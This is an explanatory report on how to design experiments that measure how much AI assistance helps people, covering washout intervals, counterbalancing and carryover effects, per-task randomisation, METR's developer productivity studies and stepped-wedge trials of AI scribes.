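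Radiologists have the most experience with washouts in studies of computer assistance. In a typical reader study, several radiologists interpret the same set of images with and without a piece of software. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which is guidance for companies whose software marks possible abnormalities on medical images, recommends at least four weeks between sessions that use the same cases. It also recommends that companies supply data to support a shorter or longer interval. The guidance isn't binding, but *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (Mallett, Halligan and colleagues, 2014) also describes intervals of at least a month as common.

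The FDA describes the purpose of the washout as "to erase reader memory of the images". Several experiments have tested how long that memory lasts by showing radiologists a mix of old and new images and asking which they had seen before. Haygood and Evans collected the results below. Guessing would score 50%.

| Images | Delay | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, shown for half a second each | None | 45–71%, depending on the radiologist's experience and the type of image |
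| Chest X-rays, shown for three seconds each | None | 65% |
| X-rays of various body parts | None | 72% |
| Chest X-rays | One to three days | 67% |
| X-rays of various body parts | About 50 days | 50% |

Radiologists' memory for X-rays is therefore poor from the start and seems to disappear within about seven weeks. In another experiment, four radiologists read a set of mammograms that included 28 they had reported on two or three years earlier. One radiologist recognised one of the 28, and the others recognised none.

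Some images can be much more memorable than others. Haygood, a radiologist, has more than once reported on an unremarkable chest X-ray and then opened it again straight away without realising she had just read it. But she recognised a patient's forearm X-ray after four years, because a tumour had visibly enlarged the channel that carries the bone's artery.

People may also repeat an earlier judgement without recognising the case. Maria Kallergi, an imaging researcher, planned to have two readers interpret scans of thyroid cancer patients, wait, and then interpret them again with extra high-resolution images. But the readers did the second reading within two days, while she was away. They insisted they hadn't remembered the scans, so she asked them to repeat the second reading a month later. The first two readings had given similar results, but the third differed significantly from both.

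The short interval may therefore have hidden the effect of the extra images. In a study of AI assistance, the same kind of memory would make the aided and unaided answers too similar, so the study would underestimate the uplift. But there were only two readers, and the third reading could have differed for other reasons. In another experiment, radiologists were no more consistent on X-rays they recognised than on those they didn't.

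Haygood and Evans conclude that a washout of three or four weeks is probably enough and that more than seven weeks is probably unnecessary. They consider counterbalancing more important and think it can replace the washout if time is short.

These intervals are a poor guide for the network experiment. Radiologists see dozens or hundreds of similar images, often for a few seconds each, whereas the novices spend a whole afternoon on one network. Haygood and Evans note that people remember images better when they look for longer, the details are distinctive and there are fewer images. The novices would almost certainly recognise the same network four weeks later, and many would remember what had gone wrong with it.

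### Forgetting the case but keeping the method

Even if radiologists forget every image, they may have learned to read images better. Suppose the software keeps marking a kind of small lesion that a radiologist tends to overlook. She may start looking for such lesions herself and continue when she no longer has the software. The recognition experiments can't show how long that habit would last, because they tested only whether people knew they had seen an image before.

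An experienced radiologist probably learns little from one more reading session compared with years of practice. A trainee has more to learn, and a complete beginner more still. A four-week washout may therefore be reasonable for specialists who read hundreds of routine images, but too short for novices who have just learned a task.

When researchers give people a different task in each session, they have little need for a washout to keep people from recognizing a task. The only other reason for a washout is to let people forget facts and methods that apply to both tasks, and the evidence from X-rays is of very little help in estimating how long that takes.

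### Studies that always put the unaided session first

Recent studies have used washouts of very different lengths, and some have given everyone the conditions in the same order. *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography* (Ramli Hamid, Ab Mumin and colleagues, 2025) had a six-week washout. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had a two-week washout. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), doctors diagnosed the same written cases twice in one day.

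| Study | Readers | Cases | Washout | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallett and colleagues | 10 | 107 bowel scans | Two months | Random |
| Ramli Hamid and colleagues | 4 | 434 mammograms | Six weeks | Unaided first |
| Kwon and colleagues | 6 | 258 breast ultrasounds | Two weeks | Unaided first |
| Li and colleagues | 42 | 40 written cases | None | Unaided first |

With a fixed order, improvement from practice is counted as uplift, and no washout can correct this. A longer washout might let people forget some of what they learned from practice, but it also gives them more time to improve in other ways. Two of the four readers in the mammography study were trainees, who presumably continued their training during the six-week washout. In a counterbalanced study, that improvement would largely cancel out.

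The mammography results would be weak even without this problem. The abstract reports significant improvements on every measure, but the average changes were small, and the numbers beside them appear to be P values between 0.14 and 0.31.

In the ultrasound study, radiologists were slightly better at separating cancers from benign lesions with the AI, and their median reading time fell from 6 seconds per case to 3. The time saving is especially hard to interpret because some of it may have come from practice or familiarity. Haygood and Evans cite an analysis of earlier reader studies in which radiologists spent less time per case as they worked through a set, and they suggest that people may read familiar images faster without recognising them.

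The least experienced radiologists improved most. The three with one year's experience correctly cleared 12 to 21 percentage points more of the benign lesions with the AI. Among the three with at least 14 years' experience, the change ranged from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 8. Either the AI or practice could explain this pattern if it mainly helps beginners. The AI is the more likely explanation, because the radiologists weren't shown the patients' diagnoses and so had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

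Kwon and colleagues concede that radiologists may have remembered some lesions subconsciously. They defend the fixed order partly by arguing that it keeps experience with the AI from affecting the unaided readings. They are right, but their argument implies that two weeks might not remove what radiologists learn from the AI. The fixed order also introduces the practice bias.

They also cite the FDA's support for sequential reading, which reduces random variation within each reader. But in the sequential design the guidance describes, radiologists see the software's marks immediately after their unaided reading, so a two-week interval loses much of that reduction. For software that is available throughout the reading, the guidance instead describes a crossover in which radiologists use the software on one half of the cases in the first session and on the other half in the second, reading the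 rest unaided each time.

Even an immediate second reading can exaggerate the benefit of AI assistance. The FDA warns that radiologists get extra time with each case and may hold back on the first reading because they know an aided one will follow. It suggests randomly choosing some cases that never get an aided reading, and telling radiologists which ones only after they have given their unaided answer.

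The orthopaedic study was closer to this sequential design. Doctors diagnosed 40 rare diseases from written descriptions, then saw suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and diagnosed the same cases again. Average accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. Of 1,680 pairs of diagnoses, 435 changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong.

The researchers warn that memory of the first round may have inflated the improvement. But the doctors couldn't look anything up between rounds, and remembering a wrong diagnosis would not by itself reveal the right one. A second look may have helped a little, but it is unlikely to explain gains of about 25 points on diseases that doctors rarely see. The result is reasonable evidence that the AI can improve an answer a doctor has already given, but weaker evidence about how doctors would do with the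 AI from the start, because the doctors in the study may have stuck to their first answers.

### A 30-minute washout

Little evidence seems to support short washouts in software engineering. In *The Effect of Noise on Software Engineers' Performance*, Romano, Scanniello and colleagues (2018) ran two crossover experiments that compared students' work in a noisy room and a quiet one. They left 30 minutes between sessions, following medical practice, but acknowledged that researchers usually don't know in advance how long a washout should be.

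In the first experiment, students answered questions about software requirements for half an hour in each session, and a test found no significant carryover. In the second, they fixed bugs for an hour in each session, and the test was significant (P = 0.036). The researchers discarded the second session and suggested that 30 minutes had been too short. That may be right, but a difference in ability between the two groups could also have produced the result.

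A half-hour break was a plausible guess for noise, which might leave people tired and stressed. It makes much less sense for knowledge, which people will still have after the break. Researchers who use the same interval in an AI experiment need to say which effect they expect to fade in that time.

### What long washouts cost

People can drop out during the gap between sessions. Romano and colleagues held their second experiment seven weeks after the first, and 13 of the 55 students didn't take part, although they could have earned an extra mark towards their course. Contractor and Reyes lost only 6 of 211 students over one week. Romano and colleagues' noise experiments were separate and voluntary, so a crossover that paid people for finishing might lose fewer. But a crossover that needs 38 complete pairs at a correlation of 0.25 would have to recruit about 50 people to allow for a similar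 loss of 24%.

A long interval may also make the estimate less precise. People's health, motivation and circumstances change, so their results in the two sessions are likely to be less correlated. If the correlation fell from 0.5 to 0.3, a crossover would need 35 people rather than 25 for every 100 in a parallel-group study.

Participants can learn about the task between sessions, which is why Li and colleagues held both rounds of the orthopaedic study on the same day. In a counterbalanced study, outside learning cancels if both groups do the same amount and benefit equally, but they may not. Novices who spent an afternoon failing to connect two computers might go home and ask a chatbot what went wrong, while those who got the network running with the AI would have no reason to. If half of the unaided group did this and raised their next scores by 8 marks, the carryover gap would grow by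 4 marks.

Researchers can ask participants not to use AI for the task during the washout, but they can't supervise participants for a month. Some people in Shen and Tamkin's pilots broke a similar rule within a single short session. People in the unaided group could use AI during a washout meant to remove its effect, which would amount to an extra, unrecorded AI session.

The AI system may also change between sessions. Li and colleagues point out that developers can update the models behind public websites without telling users. Suppose the original version adds 20 marks and an updated version, released between the sessions, adds 26. People who start with the AI get the old version and the others get the new one. The pooled estimate would be 23 marks, which describes neither version, and the results would look the same as a carryover gap of 6 marks. Researchers can avoid this by using a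 fixed version of the model for the whole study, if its developer keeps one available. In the orthopaedic study, every doctor saw suggestions that the researchers had already collected, so a later update couldn't affect them. This doesn't work when participants need to converse with the AI.

### Choosing a length

The best length for the gap depends on what researchers want to remove. A night's rest may be enough for fatigue, boredom or frustration. In the Gap Inc. experiment, employees' beliefs about AI seemed to recover within a day, though there is little direct evidence about their work. Facts probably take weeks to fade. For methods, the bottom row of the first table suggests that waiting from week 4 to week 12 would remove almost nothing more.

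For most AI assistance experiments, a gap of a day to a week is a sensible default. It removes some of the short-lived effects without giving people much time to drop out or study the task. A longer gap makes sense if researchers have evidence that the remaining carryover fades fast enough to justify the delay.

They could collect that evidence in a separate experiment. Half the participants would do the first session with the AI and half without it, and everyone would take an unaided test after the planned washout. This is the nearest equivalent to checking that no drug remains in the blood, but it takes far more people. With about 200 participants, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a carryover gap of 0.4 standard deviations if none of it had faded. If half had faded, the experiment would need about 800 participants, many more than most crossovers recruit.

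## What do balanced orders and fresh tasks remove, and what do they leave?

Balanced orders remove the effects of practice, fatigue and anything else that changes everyone's second result equally, and fresh tasks stop people from reusing answers. Neither removes the carryover gap that arises when aided and unaided sessions teach people different methods. If the work consists of many short tasks, researchers can also remove much of that gap by randomizing the condition for each task, provided participants do the tasks they are given.

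### Unequal transfer

Psychologists call the problem asymmetric transfer, because switching between conditions changes people's performance more in one direction than in the other. E. C. Poulton and P. R. Freeman warned about it in their 1966 paper *Unwanted asymmetrical transfer effects in balanced experimental designs*.

Some pairs of conditions are unlikely to cause carryover that differs between the two orders. *The Problem of Carryover Effects (2 of 2)*, a short statistics lesson, describes an experiment in which people read out a list of colour names and also name a series of colours. Practice may improve their performance on the second task, or boredom may worsen it, but the effect is probably similar in both orders, so counterbalancing works.

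Athabasca University's *Advantages and Disadvantages of Within-Subjects Designs* gives an example where balancing the order doesn't work. People who have learned deep-breathing techniques may go on using them without thinking, even when researchers tell them not to. A session after the lesson can then no longer serve as a control, and reversing the order for half of the participants doesn't fix that. An AI system that teaches a novice to test each network connection is more like the breathing lesson than the colour lists.

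*Within-Subjects Designs* (Greenwald, 1976) lists sensitization, along with practice and carryover, as a common objection to testing people under several conditions. Taking part in both conditions can make people notice what the researchers are comparing. A novice who has just used the AI might guess that the researchers expect her to do worse without it, and try less hard. If novices who start unaided don't react in a similar way, balanced orders won't cancel the effect.

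Greenwald also points out that parallel-group designs have their own context, because each person knows only one treatment. This is mostly an advantage in a study of first-time users.

### What has to be true for counterbalancing to work

Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, work out when the second session gives the same answer as a parallel-group study. They compare each person's second score with an imaginary one, the score the same person would have got if researchers had recruited them for the second session only. They need three assumptions beyond the usual ones:

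- **Equal carryover.** The carryover gap, δ, is zero.
- **Comparable groups in the second session.** The people who now have the AI don't differ from the others in some other way that affects their scores.
- **Parallel trends.** Without any earlier session, aided and unaided scores would have changed by the same amount between the two dates. An update to the AI system would break this assumption.

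Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but the first session can make them different by the second. In one of Ho and Min's examples, people who take the diabetes drug Ozempic first feel healthier and start to exercise more. A washout clears the drug from their bodies, but they keep exercising, so their blood sugar stays lower than if they had never taken the drug. An AI session could similarly lead novices to read about networks at home. That extra reading is part of δ because the first session's condition caused it.

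Ho and Min suggest measuring such changes and adjusting for them, which is enough only if all the carryover works through the changes measured. Researchers can ask novices how many hours they spent reading, but it would be much harder to measure whether the novices had become more systematic.

In another of their examples, which is close to AI assistance, someone gets an innovative problem-solving prompt in the first session and approaches every later problem differently. Ho and Min class this as a failure of parallel trends, although it seems to fit unequal carryover better, since the change occurs only in people who have had the prompt. Either way, the second session's estimate is biased.

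Because these assumptions are hard to check in advance, Ho and Min don't recommend counterbalanced designs for estimating average effects unless practical constraints require them.

### Two sets of tasks

To stop people from reusing a solution, researchers can give each person a different task, or set of tasks, in each session. But the tasks are rarely equally hard, so researchers have to balance the tasks as well as the order.

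The table shows the full layout, with equal numbers of people in each group. Suppose the AI adds 20 marks, practice adds 6, and people score 8 marks lower on set B than on set A. Assume for now that there is no carryover gap.

| Group | First session | Second session | First mark | Second mark | AI mark minus unaided mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI, set A | Unaided, set B | 64 | 42 | 22 |
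| 2 | AI, set B | Unaided, set A | 56 | 50 | 6 |
| 3 | Unaided, set A | AI, set B | 44 | 62 | 18 |
| 4 | Unaided, set B | AI, set A | 36 | 70 | 34 |

The four differences average 20, the true uplift. Each condition occurs equally often with each set and in each session, so neither practice nor difficulty favours the AI. Groups 1 and 3 form a Latin square, a grid in which every condition appears once in each row and once in each column. Groups 2 and 4 form another.

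With only groups 1 and 4, everyone would have the AI for the easier set, and the researchers would overestimate the uplift as 28. Groups 1 and 3 alone would give the correct 20, because everyone would do the easier set first and its difficulty would act like a period effect. However, the researchers would measure the uplift on set A only in the first session and on set B only in the second. If the two differed, they couldn't tell whether the tasks or the order was responsible. The Swedish coding trial had this problem, because everyone coded the long notes first. Using all four groups lets researchers separate the two explanations.

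The four-group layout does not remove the carryover gap. When δ is −4, the average difference falls to 18, as it does in a simple crossover.

Fresh tasks change what carries over and can reverse the bias. People who have used the AI may have seen more correct answers, while those who worked alone may have learned better methods. The table below gives invented values for both effects, in marks added to the next score.

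| What carries over | From an unaided session | From an AI session | Gap (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, useful only on the same task | 4 | 12 | −8 |
| Methods, useful on any similar task | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Total if people repeat the task | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| Total if people get a fresh task | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The pooled estimate is 18 if the novices repeat the task and 22 if they get a fresh one. The bias is equally large in both cases, but the fresh task overstates the AI's benefit instead of understating it. Researchers could reduce the transfer of methods by choosing two very different tasks, but this would probably lower the correlation between sessions and so reduce precision somewhat.

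Studies with more than two conditions, such as no AI, an old model, a new model and a human expert, need larger squares. Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed how to construct designs that balance the effect of the preceding treatment. With four conditions, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB are enough for each condition to immediately follow every other once.

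This balance lets researchers estimate how much each condition adds to the next session's score and adjust for it, which they can't do with two conditions and two sessions. The adjustment assumes that a condition adds the same amount whatever comes next. Without it, carryover still biases the comparison of average scores, because no condition ever follows itself. If carryover lasts one session, the bias between two conditions is a quarter of the difference between the amounts they add to the next score.

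### Radiology studies that exchange the cases

Radiologists can read many scans in one sitting, so a single session can include both conditions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in 20 brain scans. The researchers randomly split the scans into two sets. In the first session, the radiologists read one set with AI software and the other without it. At least four weeks later, they read the same scans with the conditions swapped.

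Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the same arrangement in *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software for detecting visible clinically significant prostate cancer*, with 480 scans and 16 radiologists. Each radiologist read 30 scans twice, four weeks apart, with AI assistance on half of the scans in each session.

If a radiologist gets faster between sessions, she gets faster in both conditions, so the effect of practice largely cancels within each person. Much of the effect of learning from the AI cancels too, because every radiologist has used it by the second session and any new habit can improve both her aided and unaided readings. A bias remains if the habit helps more when she works alone. Researchers also have to mix or balance the aided and unaided scans within each session, or tiredness may affect one condition more than the other.

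The scans are fresh only in the first session. In effect, each scan goes through its own crossover, with AI first for one set and unaided first for the other. A radiologist who remembers where the software placed a mark has an advantage when she later reads that scan alone, so the study would probably underestimate the uplift. After four weeks, though, she is unlikely to remember many scans, as the recognition experiments in the previous section showed.

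Memory could also hide harm caused by the AI. Kim and colleagues chose scans so that the software had marked at least one false aneurysm in half of them. Inexperienced radiologists rated 63% of the falsely marked places as certainly normal when they read without AI, but only 23% when they saw the marks. If any of them remembered a false mark, their later unaided ratings would be too suspicious as well, and the difference between the conditions would understate the harm.

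AI saved a lot of time in both studies. The average reading time for a brain scan fell from 179 seconds to 136, and the median time to read and report a prostate scan fell from 423 seconds to 185. These savings are more convincing than the one in Kwon and colleagues' ultrasound study, where everyone worked unaided first, so practice could explain part of the saving. The prostate radiologists also found 59% of the cancerous lesions with AI, compared with 40% without it, a difference too large for a few remembered scans to explain.

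The statistical analyses are weaker than the study designs. Sun and colleagues had each scan read under both conditions, but they lost precision by comparing the conditions with tests meant for unrelated groups. Kim and colleagues planned their study around the number of readings, 360, but only nine people made them.

### Three ways to assign many short tasks

Suppose the novices fix many small network faults instead of setting up one large network, and an examiner marks each repair out of 100. The AI adds 20 marks. Carryover affects only the next task, adding 6 marks to its score after an unaided task and 10 after a task with AI. The gap, δ, is therefore 6 − 10 = −4.

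| Previous task | Mark with AI | Mark unaided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 |
| Unaided | 66 | 46 |
| AI | 70 | 50 |

The uplift is 20 in every row, but comparing marks from different rows gives a wrong estimate of it. How often that happens depends on how researchers assign the tasks.

| Assignment | What the researchers compare | Estimated uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation over many tasks | 66 with 50 | 16 |
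| Crossover with one task in each condition | 60 with 40, and 66 with 50 | 18 |
| A separate coin flip for each task | The average of 66 and 70 with the average of 46 and 50 | 20 |

Under strict alternation, every AI task follows an unaided task and every unaided task follows an AI task, so the estimate includes the whole gap. A two-period crossover is the shortest alternation. Half of its marks come from first tasks, which have no carryover, so its estimate includes half of the gap. When a coin flip decides the condition for each task, AI tasks and unaided tasks are equally likely to follow either condition, so carryover raises both averages by the same 8 marks.

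For a long series of tasks, let p₁ be the share of AI tasks that follow an unaided task, and p₀ the share of unaided tasks that follow an unaided task. Then:

Estimated uplift = τ + (p₁ − p₀)δ

Alternation makes p₁ − p₀ equal to 1, and coin flips make it 0. Long blocks push it towards −1, because most tasks follow another task in the same condition. If half of the novices do ten tasks with AI and then ten without, and the others do the reverse, the estimate is 23.4, close to the effect of steady access compared with no access, which would be 24 (70 minus 46).

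Alternating between conditions can leave bias from carryover, even though it can look like the most balanced choice. In *Is spreadsheet syntax better than numeric indexing for cell selection?*, Heltweg, Riehle and Schwarz (2025) had students alternate between two ways of referring to cells in a table. Half started with spreadsheet references such as B1, and the others with numbers. The researchers recognised the risk of carryover and added a warm-up task so that nobody had to learn the experiment's software during the real tasks. But with four tasks in each series, if carryover lasted one task and differed between the notations, it would bias the result by three quarters of that difference. The students had already learned both notations in class, so the difference was probably small.

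Coin flips can give one person very uneven numbers of aided and unaided tasks. With eight tasks, about 7% of people get at least seven in the same condition. Researchers may prefer to give everyone exactly four of each in a shuffled order, but this brings back a little of the bias. If a person has the AI on the current task, only three of their other seven tasks are aided, so the previous task was slightly more likely to be unaided. With n tasks per person, the bias is δ/n, so the estimate for eight tasks is 19.5.

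Ho and Min discuss a two-session version of the coin flip, in which chance decides each person's second condition independently of the first. A regression can then include both conditions, which is impossible in an ordinary crossover because the first condition determines the second. They find this design's assumptions more credible than those of counterbalancing, but they don't advocate it because its assumptions are still too hard to verify. They also warn that the accuracy of the regression's adjustment depends on how well researchers model carryover.

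### What changes if the learning lasts

Suppose that what people learn from each task adds to all their later scores. If a coin flip decides whether each task is done with AI, the condition of the current task is unrelated to everything that came before it. Comparing all the AI tasks with all the unaided tasks across many people therefore still gives the true uplift on average, although differences in what people have learned make the estimate less precise.

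Shuffling a fixed number of tasks no longer works so well. At any unaided task, a person's other tasks include all of her AI tasks. At an AI task, they include one fewer. Her unaided tasks therefore follow slightly more AI work, on average, and the bias is half of what one task adds to the gap, however many tasks she does. With a gap of −4 marks per task, the estimate would be 18. (The gap from one short task would usually be much smaller.)

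Even when coin flips decide which tasks are done with AI, the same bias returns if researchers compare each person's AI tasks only with her own unaided tasks. This is a problem because that comparison is the usual reason for measuring each person under both conditions. A safer way to reduce noise is to adjust for something measured before the coin flip, such as a pretest or a forecast of how long the task will take.

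Learning may also shrink the benefit of the AI. Suppose the AI initially adds 20 marks, and every completed task adds half a mark to later unaided scores and nothing to later scores with AI. The uplift falls to 10.5 marks by the 20th task, and assigning the AI by coin flip estimates the average, about 15. That average is correct for the study, but it describes people who have had the AI for about half of their earlier tasks, not beginners. Researchers can estimate the uplift separately for early and late tasks, but precise estimates require many tasks.

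### METR's experiments with software developers

The leading example of random assignment by task is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI.

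The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. Afterwards they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

Carryover was probably a small problem here, because the tasks were all different and developers with five years' experience of a project presumably had little to learn about it from the AI tools of early 2025. The main analysis also adjusted for the forecasts developers made before the coin flip, instead of comparing each developer only with themselves. A within-developer comparison gave a similar result.

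Unlike in the coin-flip example, developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI, and sometimes worked on several at once. Someone could have done all the unaided tasks first, while fresh, which would have made the AI tasks look slower. The researchers heard no reports of this but couldn't rule it out. They had first tried to balance the conditions in blocks, but the developers' task lists were too short, so they switched to coin flips after 25 tasks. Excluding those 25 tasks gives a slowdown of 20%.

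Becker and colleagues raise a longer-term form of carryover, in which developers who use AI for months may lose some of their ability to work without it. AI would then appear to speed them up more, even if they were no faster with it than before. Assigning tasks by coin flip can't remove this effect, because the loss affects every unaided task in the study.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025 and failed for a different reason. By then, many developers didn't want to work without AI, and lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably made recruitment even harder.

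The follow-up collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first study. According to METR (2026), 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. A coin flip makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that developers submit and finish, and the missing tasks were often the ones where developers expected AI to help most.

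| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the follow-up figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers also worked on other tasks while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to report how long each task took. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tried to allow for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a speed-up of about 20%. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a high figure, so the estimate is a rough check on how much the missing data could matter, not a best guess.

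Asking people how much AI speeds them up would avoid the selection of tasks but bring back the problem of unreliable self-reports. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The developers in the first experiment had been wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

METR also considered assigning each developer to one condition for the whole study. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more reason to refuse to take part. The comparison would also have less statistical power.

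METR's latest experiment, a pilot reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), had no unaided condition. It randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. Because the task was fixed, participants couldn't hold back tasks. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the gain from a newer model over an older one on a single task, and it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working unaided.

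## Which designs measure people repeatedly without taking the AI away?

Researchers can test everyone unaided and then give the AI to a random half, or they can introduce it to different people at different times. In both designs, nobody goes back to unaided work after learning from the AI. Two related designs take the AI away from some people, but one measures the resulting carryover and the other keeps it out of the main result.

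### An unaided session first for everyone

Suppose all 40 novices set up their first network without AI. Researchers then give the AI to a randomly chosen half for a second network, while the rest work unaided again. The researchers compare the two groups' second marks, using each person's first mark (the baseline) to allow for differences in ability.

If marks are equally spread in both sessions, a novice who scores 10 marks above average the first time should score about 10ρ marks above average the second time. Researchers subtract this predicted advantage from the second mark. The variance of what remains is:

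σ² + ρ²σ² − 2ρ(ρσ²) = σ²(1 − ρ²)

The estimated uplift is the difference between two groups of N/2 people, so its variance is 4σ²(1 − ρ²)/N. This is 1 − ρ² times the variance in a parallel-group study, and the required sample size shrinks by the same factor, as *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* sets out for clinical trials. If a parallel-group study needs 100 people, this design needs 91 at a correlation of 0.3, 75 at 0.5 and 51 at 0.7. In a three-group example from *Power Analysis and Sample Size Planning in ANCOVA Designs*, a correlation of 0.5 cuts the total from 63 people to 48.

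A crossover would need far fewer people (25 at a correlation of 0.5). At a correlation of 0.25, which is more typical in software experiments, the baseline design needs 94 people and a total of 188 sessions instead of 100. The extra session is therefore hard to justify for precision alone.

Using a baseline is more attractive when ordinary work already provides the data. Averages over weeks of work are also likely to be more consistent than marks from a single afternoon. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial in which 238 doctors either received one of two AI systems that write up patient visits or carried on as usual. The researchers used baseline note-writing time, burnout scores and clinic days to make the three groups similar. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), firms allocated AI licences to office workers at random, and the researchers checked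 that the two groups had worked in similar ways beforehand.

According to HealthDay's *AI based ambient scribes may reduce physician documentation time* (2025), the main outcome of the scribe trial was the change from baseline in note-writing time. Subtracting the whole baseline is riskier than adjusting for it, because subtraction requires 2(1 − ρ) times as many people as a parallel-group study, where ρ is the correlation between baseline and later measurements. If a parallel-group study needs 100 people, subtraction needs 150 at a correlation of 0.25. If doctors' note-writing times have a correlation of 0.9, the choice of method hardly matters, since subtraction needs 20 people and adjustment needs 19.

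When an assistant does most of a task, people's unaided baseline marks may predict their aided marks poorly. If the correlation between the baseline and the second mark is 0.5 in the unaided group but 0.1 in the AI group, the reduction in sample size depends on the average, 0.3, and the study needs 91 people. In a reasonably large study, a baseline that doesn't predict the second mark wastes a session but doesn't make the adjusted estimate noticeably less precise.

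### Why the carryover gap disappears

If everyone gets the same condition in the first session, whatever people learned or failed to learn in it is equal on average in both groups when the second session starts. In a crossover, the two groups start the second session with different histories. Liu and Zhang found that 14 of the 33 political science papers they reviewed gave everyone the same first condition, and they point out that such studies don't face the problem of unequal carryover.

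Dropout also biases the comparison less if researchers wait until the second session to assign people to groups. Novices who quit after a frustrating first session leave before the groups exist, so their leaving can't make one group more skilled than the other.

But the study now measures the uplift for people who have practised. In the earlier example, where practice helps mainly with unaided work, the estimate would be 15 marks. This is correct for people with an afternoon's experience but 5 marks too low for beginners.

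The logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* showed that practice alone can change people a good deal. But the baseline period changes very little for experienced workers such as the doctors in the scribe trial, because they had already been writing notes for years.

Researchers who want to measure the uplift for beginners can replace the first network with a short pretest of related skills. A 20-minute test teaches participants less than an afternoon's work does, and it costs less. If pretest scores have a correlation of 0.4 with the later mark, the study needs 84 people for every 100 it would need without the pretest.

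### Staggered starts

In a waiting-list design, a random half of the novices get the AI in the first session and keep it, while the others work unaided until the second. The first session is an ordinary parallel-group comparison. In the second, everyone has the AI, so there is no unaided group for a direct comparison.

A waiting list therefore only slightly reduces the number of participants needed, but it may make recruitment easier. Many developers in METR's follow-up study didn't want to work without AI, and a short wait might put off fewer of them. Unless the task is fixed, though, they might save their hardest work until they get the AI, which would make their unaided work look too good.

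Stepped-wedge trials use several start dates. The name comes from a 1980s hepatitis study in the Gambia, and the design suits vaccines because nobody can withdraw a vaccine after giving it. The next table shows three groups of novices who start using the AI in different sessions. The AI adds 20 marks, and practice adds 6 marks for each earlier session.

| Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
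|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early start | 40 | 66 (AI) | 72 (AI) | 78 (AI) |
| Middle start | 40 | 46 | 72 (AI) | 78 (AI) |
| Late start | 40 | 46 | 52 | 78 (AI) |

The early group gains 26 marks when it gets the AI. The other two groups gain 6 between the same sessions without it, so practice accounts for 6 of the 26 marks and the AI for 20. The third session gives the same 20-mark effect (72 minus 52). If the uplift is constant and any two sessions have a correlation of 0.5, this design needs about 40 people for every 100 in a parallel-group study, though each person does four sessions.

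In a trial of this kind at the University of Wisconsin, 66 clinicians were randomly assigned to start using an AI scribe in one of three waves (Afshar and Baumann, 2026, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*). 2 Minute Medicine's *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* describes three six-week waves within 24 weeks. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* reports that the hospital system couldn't practically give everyone the software at once, so it had a reason to stagger the starts anyway.

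The team assumed a correlation of 0.65 between a clinician's answers at different times, and calculated an 85% chance of detecting a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. A parallel-group trial that surveyed each clinician once would have needed about 220 people for the same chance.

Repeated measurement also helped because the waves differed by chance before the trial. The last wave averaged 3.1 out of 5 for professional fulfilment, compared with 3.7 and 3.6 in the other two. A researcher who compared the waves only once could have mistaken that difference for an effect of the software.

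The scribe cut the time clinicians spent on notes by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day in an analysis that excluded the most extreme 0.5% of observations. Its effect on fulfilment was small and not statistically significant. In interviews with ten of the clinicians, nearly all said they would be disappointed or consider leaving if they lost the software, so a crossover might have been hard to finish.

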